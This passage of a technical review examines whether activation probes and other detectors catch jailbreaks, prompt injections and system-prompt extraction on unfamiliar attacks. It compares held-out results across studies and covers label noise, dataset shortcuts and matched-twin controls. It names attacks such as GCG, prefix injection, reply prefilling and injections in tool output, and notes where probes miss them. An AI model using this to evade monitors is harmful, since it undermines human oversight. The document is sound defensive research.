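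Ministral's better results may have a similar explanation. Because so many attacks worked on it, its balanced dataset was nearly six times as large as Llama-3.2-3B's. At least one method succeeded more than 90% of the time, so a probe that always predicted success would score over 90% on it. A model with little safety training may also have a simpler boundary between refusing and complying, but these accuracies don't show that.

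### An earlier version with balanced test sets

A 2024 workshop version of the study avoids part of the problem. In it, Kirch and colleagues used only Gemma-7B, probed layer 17, and held out nine methods in turn. They balanced every held-out set, so a probe that gives every prompt of a method the same prediction scores exactly 50%. Balancing left between 62 and 202 prompts per method.

The linear probe averaged 64% accuracy on held-out methods and 93% on familiar ones. The MLP averaged 59% and 87%, respectively. Accuracy was below 50% for some methods, which here means the probe predicted success more often for failed attacks than for successful ones, although with so few prompts a small shortfall could be due to chance.

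This result is better evidence of a real gap than the larger study provides. The 64% accuracy is above chance, which suggests that some of what the probe learned carries over to held-out attacks. The probe may rank examples somewhat better than that figure indicates, because a misplaced threshold lowers accuracy even on balanced sets. Part of the 29-point drop probably occurs because the probe no longer benefits from recognising the attack method, which raises accuracy on familiar attacks but doesn't help within a single method.

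The two versions differ in more than balancing, so their results aren't directly comparable. An attack with five example dialogues succeeded on 83% of requests to Gemma in the earlier version, while no method succeeded on more than 35% in the later one.

### Do the attacks use different features?

Kirch and colleagues conclude that jailbreak success depends on "complex, non-overlapping features" specific to each attack and model. Their results are consistent with this conclusion, because if role-play and encodings defeat refusal through unrelated changes in the activations, a probe trained on one will predict poorly on the other.

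But the same results could arise even if the attacks didn't work differently inside the model. All the attacks might share a feature whose level differs by method, so that one threshold doesn't work for all of them. Or training might have led the probe to rely more on signs of the method than on a shared sign of compliance, because signs of the method predicted the label more easily in the training data.

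The researchers acknowledge that universal features may exist without these kinds of probe detecting them. By "universal" they mean features simple enough for current probes to find. Their experiment shows that standard training on about nine attack methods did not reliably produce a usable detector for the next one, but it does not establish whether a suitable direction exists.

The held-out test gives little support to the claim that the features are non-linear. On familiar methods, the linear probe was within a point of the best of the three probes on every model, and on held-out methods it had the highest mean on three of the five models. The researchers' main evidence for non-linearity comes from transfer between layers and from experiments that altered activations.

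The probes did poorly even though the held-out prompts reused the training requests and methods related to the held-out one stayed in training, both of which should have made the test easier. On Gemma, for example, the ten most successful methods appear to include two variants of prefix injection, where the attacker asks the model to begin its answer with a given phrase, and two methods where the attacker asks for a particular answer style.

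### An intent score that ranks successful attacks last

Luo and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on intent labels could also predict attack success. They inserted three learned vectors at a fixed place in the system message of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how strongly the last token of the prompt attended to them in 20 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A set of small decision trees combined the 20 measurements into one score. The training data were ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, with no jailbreaks.

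Wrapping 100 harmful requests in jailbreak templates raised the share that succeeded from 5% to 27%. The score tended to rank the 27 successes below the 73 failures, with an AUROC of 0.220. This reversal did not depend on the templates, since the AUROC was 0.128 on the same requests in plain words, though only five of those succeeded. Llama refused the other 95 plain requests, and 23 of them succeeded once wrapped. The score tended to rank these 23 below the other 72, with an AUROC of 0.254.

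A filter built on the score would be better at blocking attacks that fail anyway than attacks that succeed. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of harmless prompts, it removed 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones, missing 23 of 27. It still stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would for the same share of harmless prompts blocked.

One plausible explanation is that Llama refuses the requests whose harmfulness it registers most strongly, so the attacks that succeed are mostly those it registers weakly. Luo and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that wrapping weakens the features the score relies on and separately changes whatever governs compliance.

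An AUROC of 0.220 is still informative, because reversing the score's sign gives an AUROC of 0.780 for predicting success among harmful prompts. This single score therefore tracks the switch moderately well on these prompts, even though it was never trained on success or on any jailbreak.

The researchers also tested the score on seven stronger attacks that were not in its training data. With labels from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, the AUROC was 0.19 for GCG and 0.20 for AutoDAN, two attacks that optimise the prompt by automated search. It was between 0.28 and 0.35 for three others, and 0.48 for both PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, and many-shot prompting, which uses a long series of example dialogues. Reversing the score would therefore predict success fairly well for GCG and AutoDAN, but would be almost useless for PAIR and many-shot prompting. When another language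 model, Qwen3-14B, was the grader, two of the three middle attacks also moved to about chance. This is some evidence that no single coordinate works for every route, but the researchers tested only one of many possible coordinates.

### How the label decides which coordinate is tested

A held-out test on success labels can give different results from one on intent labels, even for the same routes. To see why, suppose for simplicity that the model's activations contain only two relevant quantities, the strengths of the harm signal and the refusal signal.

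| Prompt | Harm | Refusal | Harm minus refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack the model refuses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attack that succeeds | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A probe trained on intent has to score both attacks above the harmless request. The harm column does this, and it also ranks the successful attack below the failed one, as in the Llama experiment. A probe that has to separate successful attacks from failed ones will do best with the refusal column, with its sign reversed. Harmless requests score even higher than successful attacks on that reversed column. A probe therefore needs the difference between the two columns to separate successful attacks from everything else.

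If the held-out route removes the refusal signal but leaves the harm signal alone, an intent probe will show no gap. If the route instead hides the harm from the model, so that the model never starts to refuse, the intent probe will fail while the refusal coordinate gives the right answer. A small gap on intent labels is therefore evidence about the harm signal, but provides little evidence about whether one coordinate tracks the switch.

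Real models show a similar separation in a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model is supposed to treat as data. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two linear probes on the same measurements of how each attention head divides the last token's attention between the developer's instructions and the data. One probe predicts whether an injection is present, and the other predicts whether the model will follow it.

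The two probes relied on largely different heads, and their weight vectors were nearly at right angles. For Qwen3-8B, the presence probe typically used about ten heads, while the success probe used between 100 and 300. Across six models and four tasks, the success probe separated injections that worked from ones that failed with an average AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.707 for the presence probe's score. The presence probe's figure is above 0.5, whereas the intent score on Llama was far below it. A score trained on one label can therefore be positively or negatively related to the other label, depending on the attack and the model.

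Qin and colleagues also trained a single linear probe to separate successful injections from both failed injections and clean text. Its AUROC on injections was 0.949, almost as good as the dedicated success probe. So one coordinate can separate successful injections from the other two groups, as in the last column of the table, at least when the types of attack appeared in training.

Their transfer test covers only the presence probe. They trained it on one of six attack types and tested it on each of the others, and every pair gave an AUROC of 1.000. All six types put an instruction where data should be, so the probe only has to detect that. Detecting an attack is easier than predicting whether it will succeed, and the test doesn't show that success can be predicted for unfamiliar attacks.

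A test against optimised attacks gives a little evidence about the success probe. The researchers used GCG and AutoDAN to find injections that would work on Qwen3-8B while evading one of the two probes. When GCG targeted the success probe, the combined detector caught 73.3% of the successful injections, compared with 94.0% of ordinary ones. It caught every successful injection in the other three conditions, but those contained only one failed injection in total, so a detector that flagged everything would have done equally well.

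### Training on success and holding out a template

Luo and colleagues then used the same internal measurements to train new readouts on labels of whether each attack succeeded. The AUROC was 0.930 in cross-validation on the 100 wrapped requests and 0.875 (95% interval 0.800 to 0.939) when they held out a whole template. The gap is about 0.055, but the interval includes 0.930, so the data are consistent with no gap.

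They included the baseline that the larger study needed, a predictor that uses only each template's success rate. It trailed the readout's 0.930 by 0.156, so it scored about 0.774. Recognising the template could therefore account for a good part of the 0.930. It can't account for the 0.875 in the same way, because the readout had no successes or failures from the held-out template to learn a rate from.

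The held-out figure presumably pools all five templates, since three of them had only two successes each. If so, the 27 successes and 73 failures form 1,971 success-failure pairs, and only 15.4% of these involve two prompts from the same template. The figure then mostly measures whether a success under one template scores higher than a failure under another. This requires scores to be comparable across templates, and on this small sample they were, which mildly supports a shared cut-off as well as a shared ranking.

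On 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, a more varied collection of jailbreaks, the success-trained readout reached 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a model that used only word frequencies. The 0.725 is another cross-validated score, with other WildJailbreak prompts in the training data, so it does not measure transfer from the templates to WildJailbreak. The readout did worse on familiar but varied jailbreaks than on an unseen template, which suggests that the five templates are an unusually easy set.

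### Why one gap is large and the other small

The two studies differ in nearly every part of the design that could affect the gap.

| | Kirch and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out routes | Ten varied attack methods | Five English templates |
| Requests in the held-out test | Same as in training | New |
| Input to the probe | Activations at the last prompt token, averaged over layers | Attention to a fixed position |
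| Type of probe | Linear, MLP, transformer | Decision trees |
| Measure | Accuracy at a fixed threshold | AUROC |
| Successful attacks per model | About 500 to 3,900 | 27 |

The most important difference is probably how similar the routes are. Each of Luo's templates leaves the request readable and adds a reason to comply, such as a fictional role or a claim of authority. When one template is held out, the readout can still learn about that kind of pressure from the other four. The larger collection mixes personas with encodings, altered spelling and optimised suffixes, so a held-out method may be quite different from even the most similar method in training. Luo and colleagues say they don't claim transfer across attack paradigms.

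Accuracy falls when a new attack method shifts all scores together, but AUROC within that method does not, so some of the large gap could disappear if it were measured by AUROC. The difference in requests would tend to narrow the contrast between the two studies, because Luo's readout was tested on requests it had never seen and Kirch's probes were not.

The small gap is limited evidence about a single direction, because Luo's trees combine many measurements non-linearly and their output, though one number, is not a projection. On intent labels, the group found that linear readouts performed much worse on translated prompts, reworded prompts and WildJailbreak, with mean AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.64 against 0.75 for the trees. A linear readout trained to predict attack success might also have lost more than 0.055 on an unseen template.

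An experiment on Kirch's dataset could resolve much of this by holding out one method and one group of requests together, then reporting the AUROC within each held-out method. Values near 0.9 would mean the probes had found a shared direction and needed only a new threshold for each method, while values near 0.5 would mean the learned direction itself does not transfer.

### When the grader changes the label

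Success labels also depend on how the answers are graded. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open models with several graders. Translation into rare languages succeeded 96.0% of the time on average when they graded answers by searching for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a Qwen3 model graded them using a stricter scoring guide.

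Disagreement between the graders is worse for a held-out test than ordinary noise, because it is concentrated in particular routes. One grader labels almost all translation attacks as successes, while the other labels almost all of them as failures. Probes trained on the two sets of labels separately would learn opposite associations for translated prompts and could apply them to the held-out route. The HarmBench grader may also count some answers in rare languages or encodings as failures even when the model complied, because one of its instructions accepts only answers that are in English or that an English speaker could easily recognise as harmful.

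Luo and colleagues obtained the 0.930 with labels from Llama Guard 3. When they relabelled the same answers with Qwen3-14B, only 14 of the 27 successes remained and the figure fell to 0.883. With so few successes, they could no longer tell whether the readout predicted more than each template's success rate. The intent score's AUROC stayed at 0.220 under both graders, so its reversal is the firmer of their two findings.

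Randomness in the model's answers also limits how well a probe can predict success. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request, half of the requests produced at least one success under the stricter grader. A label based on a single answer depends partly on which answer was sampled, so even an ideal probe that reads only the prompt can't predict every label.

### A route that leaves the prompt unchanged

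*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* studies a route in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply. This leaves the prompt unchanged, and the activations at the prompt's tokens don't depend on later text, so a probe that reads only those activations can't detect the switch in behaviour.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a harm probe on the prompt tokens of four small models separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.990 to 1.000, but predicted the models' behaviour under attack with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.52. Any coordinate read from those tokens has the same value with or without the attack, so no probe on them could detect the change, whatever its training data, though a coordinate read from the reply might reveal it. The harm probe would still be useful for monitoring intent, because harmful requests that the models answered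 scored 0.91 to 0.98 on average, compared with 0.04 to 0.12 for harmless ones.

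## Held-out datasets and attack categories when the probe predicts malicious input

Datasets usually come with labels for malicious intent, so researchers don't have to run each attack and grade the model's answer. Held-out tests can therefore be much larger than those for attack success. Fomin used 105,034 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and injections hidden in e-mails, code, tables or the output of software tools. The harmless ones include general questions, writing tasks and office e-mails. He merged the two password datasets and held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn.

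His main probe is linear. He compared its AUROC in five-fold cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both the training and test data, with its AUROC on datasets left out of training.

| Model | Cross-validation | Held-out datasets | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
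| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two scores for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points, slightly more than the reported gap. On Llama, the share of attack-harmless pairs that the probe puts in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. Part of this rise may come from pooling scores across folds.

The cross-validation scores are also less impressive than they look, because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. Given the published dataset sizes and malicious shares, a predictor using only the malicious share of each prompt's source dataset as its score would have an AUROC of about 0.97. This predictor would be useless on a new dataset, but the probe's AUROC of 0.996 is only slightly better.

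Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points across five of the six datasets that contain both classes, so one-class datasets can't account for the whole gap. Fomin left the sixth, BIPIA, out of this average because 95% of its prompts are malicious.

Six datasets come with official test sets, which also allows a comparison of accuracy on the same source with and without its own examples in training. Without those examples, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on jayavibhav, a mixture of jailbreaks and injections, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on SafeGuard, another mixed collection. On the Enron e-mails, which are all harmless, it fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. These gaps average 14 points, but they are approximate because the two figures for each dataset come from different samples.

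### Results for individual datasets

The table gives the percentage of prompts that the linear probe classified correctly on eight held-out datasets, with the threshold at 0.5. Six of the datasets contain only attacks, so their percentages are the share of attacks caught. The other two, BIPIA and WildJailbreak, also contain a few harmless prompts. The last column is from a partial repeat of the experiment on a larger Llama model, using a middle layer.

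| Dataset | Contents | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 90.8 | 97.7 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 42.8 | 45.5 |
| WildJailbreak | Role-play and similar jailbreaks | 78.6 | 89.7 |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8 | 50.2 |
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool output | 98.9 | 28.7 |
| BIPIA | Injections in e-mails, code and tables | 63.1 | 59.5 |
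| LLMail | Injections in e-mails | 71.4 | 54.2 |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 79.4 | 85.6 |

The probe's detection rate varies most between models on InjecAgent. It detected 98.9% of the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. On the larger Llama model, it detected 28.7% from the middle layer and 64.8% from the last layer. A developer therefore can't assume that a good held-out result will carry over to another layer or another model, even one from the same family.

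The 42.8% for HarmBench is the share of requests above a fixed threshold, so it doesn't show how well the probe ranks them against harmless prompts. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin trained similar probes on 13 datasets and compared each held-out dataset's attacks with a shared pool of harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.800 to 0.983 across the nine datasets with attacks and averaged about 0.90. It was 0.809 for HarmBench and 0.983 for AdvBench, so the probe tends to score HarmBench requests above harmless prompts, but much less reliably than it does AdvBench requests. A badly placed threshold may account for some of the misses on HarmBench, but the probe also ranks those requests less well.

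### Holding out a whole category

Fomin then removed entire categories. When he tested on HarmBench, for example, AdvBench was now missing from training as well.

| Category | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The pooled AUROC fell by a further 2.8 points. Accuracy fell by far the most on harmful requests, where the two datasets resemble each other. Their activations have an average similarity of 0.625, compared with 0.550 between these prompts and others. When only one of the two datasets is held out, the probe can still train on similar prompts from the other.

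Plain harmful requests are not an attack route, because they contain nothing designed to overcome a refusal. The probe missed more than half of them, even though it was trained on jailbreaks, many of which contain a harmful request inside a longer prompt. A probe that had learned to detect harm in general should recognise plain requests easily, so this result suggests that the probe relies partly on signs of the jailbreak or injection itself, such as a persona or a misplaced instruction.

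Average accuracy on indirect injections fell by only 0.7 points, but the individual datasets moved in opposite directions. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when BIPIA and InjecAgent were left out of training along with it, so training on those two datasets seems to have made the probe worse at detecting the injections in LLMail. Given the small overall change, accuracy on BIPIA and InjecAgent combined must have fallen by about six or seven points.

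Differences of a point or two in this comparison mean little, because the two sets of results probably come from different runs. The size-weighted average for the three injection datasets is 67.7% with one dataset held out, but the category table has 62.3%. This discrepancy is too small to explain the 26.5-point fall for harmful requests.

Datasets in the same category often differ more than the categories do. With one dataset held out, the three attack categories average within nine points of each other. Within categories, AdvBench and HarmBench are 48 points apart, InjecAgent and BIPIA are 36 apart, and WildJailbreak and Yanismiraoui are 23 apart.

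A dataset differs from a route because it also has its own format, topics, languages and sources of text. InjecAgent places instructions in a tool's output and includes machine-readable descriptions of the available tools, whereas BIPIA adds instructions to the end of an e-mail, a table or a piece of code. If a probe trained on one fails on the other, the attack may work differently inside the model, or the surrounding text may just differ from the training data.

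### Looking for shortcuts

Fomin tested how easily a linear classifier could tell 18 datasets apart, using either raw activations or features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separately trained network that converts an activation into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. The SAE for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at an average token. The classifier identified the correct dataset for 96.6% of prompts from the SAE features and for 89.1% from the raw last-layer activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

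These figures show that a probe could use dataset identity as a shortcut. To find out which features depend on particular datasets, he trained a malicious-input probe on the SAE features and compared its weights across folds. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j with all the datasets in training, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset i. The feature's coefficient retention is

rⱼ = minimum over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

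Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when the probe is trained on all datasets and at least 1.7 in most folds, but only 0.06 when jayavibhav is held out. Its retention is 0.06 / 2.0 = 0.03. One real feature had a retention this low without jayavibhav. A negative retention means the weight changed sign, so the probe now treats the feature as evidence against an attack instead of for one.

He classed a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama were shortcuts (28%), as were 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). The Llama share rises from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

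Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, so they would have looked useful in a simple comparison of the two classes.

A feature can have low retention without being an artefact of data collection. Six of the shortcuts depended on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the password-extraction prompts. Without those prompts, a feature that detects password extraction would lose much of its weight, and so would one that detects a quirk of Mosscap's formatting. Low retention therefore doesn't show whether a signal is specific to the route or to the dataset. A weight can also shrink because training shifts it to another feature that carries much the same information.

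Fomin concedes that these shortcuts may not cause the gap. Removing all 14 lowered the held-out AUROC only from 0.867 to 0.866, averaged over the datasets that contain both classes. AUROC rose by 0.028 on deepset, a small collection of injections, and fell by 0.024 on jayavibhav. He suggests that other features compensated. This is plausible, since the probe still had thousands of features, many of which would also count as shortcuts. Among the 200 features with the largest weights, 43% had a retention below 0.5.

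### The projection test

Another test removed dataset information from the raw activations. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the 17 datasets, extracted the 16 directions that its weights relied on most, and subtracted each activation's component along them. If the columns of V are these directions, at right angles and of length one, the new activation is

h′ = h − V Vᵀh

He then retrained the malicious-input probe on the new activations and repeated the held-out test. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points on average, though it should have improved if dataset identity were a separable nuisance. Removing 16 random directions instead changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average across ten trials.

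The effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The removed directions also contained 9.2% of the original probe's weight vector, compared with the 0.4% expected for random directions (16 out of 4,096).

Fomin interprets this as partial overlap between the directions that identify datasets and those that identify attacks, and says it doesn't prove that the two signals are causally entangled. Some overlap is unavoidable when datasets contain different attacks. A direction may identify InjecAgent because it encodes the presence of an instruction inside tool output. Removing that direction would then remove part of the evidence that the prompt is malicious.

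### Seven attempted fixes

The projection was one of seven changes he tried. The table shows how each affected average accuracy on held-out datasets. All the results are for Llama-3.1-8B except the last, which is for Gemma-3-27B.

| Change | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove 16 dataset-identifying directions | −1.75 |
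| Weight prompts by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to the 14-point average gap on the six datasets with official test sets. The first method, domain-adversarial training, gave unstable results. It raised accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points but lowered it on Mosscap by 9, and Fomin found no settings that improved the average consistently across random seeds. He did not search the settings exhaustively, so better ones may exist.

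The reweighting methods change how much each known dataset counts, but they can't add information about an attack that appears in none of those datasets.

Changing the model's input has worked somewhat better. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin appended a short instruction to the user's message, asking the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They read the activation at the end of this instruction, then discarded the instruction before the model wrote its real answer. Average AUROC on held-out datasets rose by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B. On HarmBench, AUROC with Llama rose from 0.809 to 0.911.

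An instruction that used the meaningless labels A and B raised the average on Llama by 3.6 points, almost as much. The gain in ranking therefore seems to come from asking for a classification, whatever the classes are. David and Fomin don't claim that this closes the gap with cross-validation.

They also tested a single direction that required no probe training, computed by subtracting the average harmless activation from the average malicious activation over all attack sources but one. With no added instruction, this direction separated the held-out source's attacks from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.93 on Llama, 0.96 on Qwen and 0.74 on Gemma. Every test used the same pool of harmless prompts, which made the task easier than if the harmless data had also been new. The Llama and Qwen results still show that a single direction for malicious intent can transfer fairly well across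 datasets, but they don't show that it tracks whether an attack succeeds.

### Twenty-nine datasets and five probe designs

David, Fomin and LeVi repeated the held-out test on Llama-3.1-8B with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts in *Latent Undertow*, a study mainly of how typing errors affect probes. They compared five probe designs to see whether a better probe would transfer better. One reads only the last token of the user's message, one averages the last 16 tokens, and three read the whole message. Of these three, the MLP averages over tokens after a non-linear step, the attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, and MultiMax selects the strongest signals.

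| Probe | Mean AUROC | Pooled AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
| Linear, last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
| MLP | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Attention | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.998. The AUROCs in the table cover only the seven datasets that contain both classes, while accuracy covers all 29.

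The MLP's mean AUROC is almost ten points higher than its pooled AUROC. It ranks prompts fairly well within a dataset, but its scores aren't comparable between folds. The same problem may explain why replacing the linear probe with an MLP in Fomin's earlier study lowered pooled AUROC from 0.912 to 0.841 but accuracy by only 1.7 points.

David's group concludes that the held-out dataset affects accuracy more than the probe design does. The best and worst designs differ by less than five points in average accuracy, while each design's accuracy has a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points across datasets. With the threshold reset for each dataset to give a 1% false-positive rate, the last-token probe caught 93.5% of attacks in SafeGuard and 2.4% in BIPIA.

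However, probe design has large effects on particular datasets that the averages don't show. The last-token probe caught every attack in InjecAgent, whereas MultiMax caught 6.6%. On xLAM, a collection of harmless requests that involve software tools, the last-token probe was right 7.3% of the time and MultiMax 99.9%. A developer who chose by average accuracy would pick MultiMax and might not notice that it missed nearly all the InjecAgent attacks.

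These results also cast doubt on the perfect score for InjecAgent. The last-token probe flagged 92.7% of the harmless prompts in xLAM and 99.6% of those in APIGen-MT, which contains harmless conversations with tool use. It may therefore have recognised the tool format in InjecAgent rather than the attack. The evidence is indirect, because each held-out test uses a separately trained probe. A direct check needs harmless prompts in the same format as the attacks. When Kale and Vishwanath paired prompt injections with such harmless prompts, the median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87, even in applications that the probe had seen in training.

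The additional training data had mixed effects. Compared with Fomin's earlier probe, which also read the last layer at the last token of the user's message, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 76.7% on jayavibhav and from 71.4% to 79.0% on LLMail. Accuracy stayed at about 43% on HarmBench and fell from 63.1% to 40.4% on BIPIA. False positives on OpenOrca, a collection of ordinary instructions, rose from 2.0% to 39.1%. The two studies trained their probes differently, so not all of these changes come from the data, but the results show that more training data doesn't guarantee better transfer.

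### Two detectors with small gaps on new attacks

AdvGuard, the detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, uses the text of the queries and how they relate to each other over a session, not the model's activations. Its 99.98% average on held-out attacks therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the results above.

A text classifier first checks each query for an obvious attempt to extract the system prompt. A separate model then turns the query into a vector, and AdvGuard links the query to the most similar earlier one if the two are close enough. When a group of linked queries becomes unusually large, a graph neural network classifies the group from the pattern and strength of its links, without using the text of the queries.

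The four held-out families produce their queries differently. One paraphrases requests, one optimises them, one trains an attacking agent by reinforcement learning, and one mutates existing prompts. AdvGuard caught 99.90% of one family and 100% of the other three. But the families are alike in the respect that matters most to this detector, because all four produce many related queries in pursuit of the same goal, which is the pattern the graph network is designed to detect. In a separate test, AdvGuard caught 45.2% of attacks when it classified groups of at least five queries and 98.0% when the minimum was 30.

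The harmless prompts were probably easy too. The held-out test drew them from the same pool as training, so only the attacks were new. The study's main single-turn tests use school mathematics problems, film reviews, reading questions and general instructions, which rarely form long chains of similar queries. On real conversations from the WildChat dataset, AdvGuard flagged 3.4% of harmless queries. In the jailbreak test, it caught 93.65% of jailbreaks but flagged 10.11% of harmless queries.

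The other detector, TaskTracker, does read activations. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) designed it in *Get my drift?* to detect instructions planted in documents that a model retrieves. It takes the last-token activation before and after the model reads a document, and passes the difference to a linear probe. The planted instructions in the training data were ordinary tasks, such as answering trivia questions. The test data included jailbreaks, harmful questions and coding tasks. The AUROC in the best layer was above 0.99 on all six models.

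The researchers in this study took the test attacks, and some of the test documents, from datasets they had not used in training. But some documents in both training and testing came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and the researchers built all the examples in a similar way. Fomin is therefore only partly right to describe the study as holding out attack types while training and testing within the same datasets.

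TaskTracker's task may be easier than Fomin's because the probe only has to detect an instruction where data should be, as in the presence test by Qin and colleagues. TaskTracker's scores were also similar whether or not the model carried out the instruction, so its success is weak evidence that a probe can detect the switch from refusal to compliance.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested TaskTracker on a private collection of about 13,000 examples with longer documents, more languages, encoded text and subtler injections. The detector had transferred almost perfectly to new attack types, but on one model, Phi-3 14B, its AUROC fell from 0.996 on their own test set to 0.934 on the private collection. Retraining on data similar to the private collection raised the second figure to 0.989.

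## Separating a new attack route from a new writing style

The private collection that lowered TaskTracker's score differed from the detector's training data in several ways, so it is unclear which differences caused the drop. Most held-out tests have this problem because a new attack usually differs from earlier ones in both its text and its effect on the model. An optimised suffix, for example, may suppress refusal in a different way from other attacks, but it also adds gibberish to the end of the prompt, close to where many probes read activations.

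The surface style of a prompt can distort a held-out score in either direction. A probe may miss a new attack only because the prompt is longer or more garbled than any in training, which makes the routes look less alike than they are. It may also catch a new attack because the prompt shares formatting with the old ones, which makes the probe look more general than it is.

An evaluator can separate the effects of attack route and writing style by changing one while keeping the other fixed. Suppose a probe catches 95% of familiar role-play attacks and 60% of unfamiliar suffix attacks. If adding random characters to the role-play attacks also lowers detection to about 60%, garbled text is enough to explain the drop. If detection stays at 95%, something else about suffix attacks must be responsible.

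Some attack routes can't be rewritten in plain English without removing the attack itself. A translation attack, for example, depends on the prompt being in another language. In that case, the evaluator can translate harmless prompts into the same language and check whether the probe flags them.

### Baselines that never see the model

The easiest control to run is a classifier that reads only the text of the prompt, using the same examples, labels and folds as the probe's test. If it scores as well as the probe, surface features could account for the probe's result, though the probe may still be using something else.

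*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains four such baselines on the same eight folds as its probes and compares the probes with the best of the four. The first baseline counts words, giving less weight to those that occur in most prompts. The second also counts pairs of neighbouring words, the third counts sequences of three to five characters, and the fourth uses only the prompt's length in characters.

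Length alone can help distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, the harmful prompts were slightly longer (86.0 characters against 73.8), so length alone gave an AUROC of 0.654. All the encodings in the study preserve the order of lengths, so length still separates the prompts to the same degree in every encoded version. In Luo and colleagues' data, length alone gave AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.62, so it explains little of their intent score's performance.

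### Matched twins

A matched twin is a harmless example that copies everything about an attack except the attack itself. Kale and Vishwanath built such twins for prompt injections using AgentDojo, a simulated environment where AI agents carry out tasks with banking, office, Slack and travel applications. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill in which an attacker has hidden a request for another payment.

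In the usual test, the positives are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negatives are other moments from the same attacked runs. Positives therefore also differ from negatives in their place in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read. A baseline using only seven numbers, four for position and three for length, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the text itself. Position alone gave 0.80 to 0.86. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) had already compared attacks with clean runs at the same step for a single web agent. Kale and Vishwanath report that a metadata baseline scored 1.000 on that agent.

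The clean twin is the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. Position and task are the same in both runs, so a probe that flags the clean twin is reacting to the situation. In a check on four of the six models, 85–89% of pairs were identical except for the injected text. This comparison produced the fall in median AUROC from 0.99 to 0.87 mentioned earlier, in applications the standard probe had seen in training.

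The pair tested three other variants. A look-alike keeps the attack's formatted block, including a forged signature from the user, but contains a harmless notice, such as one about a moved meeting. A probe that flags it seems to be responding to the formatting. A harmless instruction asks a human reader to do something ordinary, such as bring a laptop to a workshop. A plain-text attack keeps the attacker's request and drops the formatted block, so a probe that misses it was probably relying on the block.

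The table gives the median percentage flagged at a threshold of 0.5. "Matched" is a probe whose training data also included clean runs with the twins, look-alikes and plain-text attacks.

| Test case | Standard, seen apps | Matched, seen apps | Standard, new apps | Matched, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Look-alike | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
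| Plain-text attack | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

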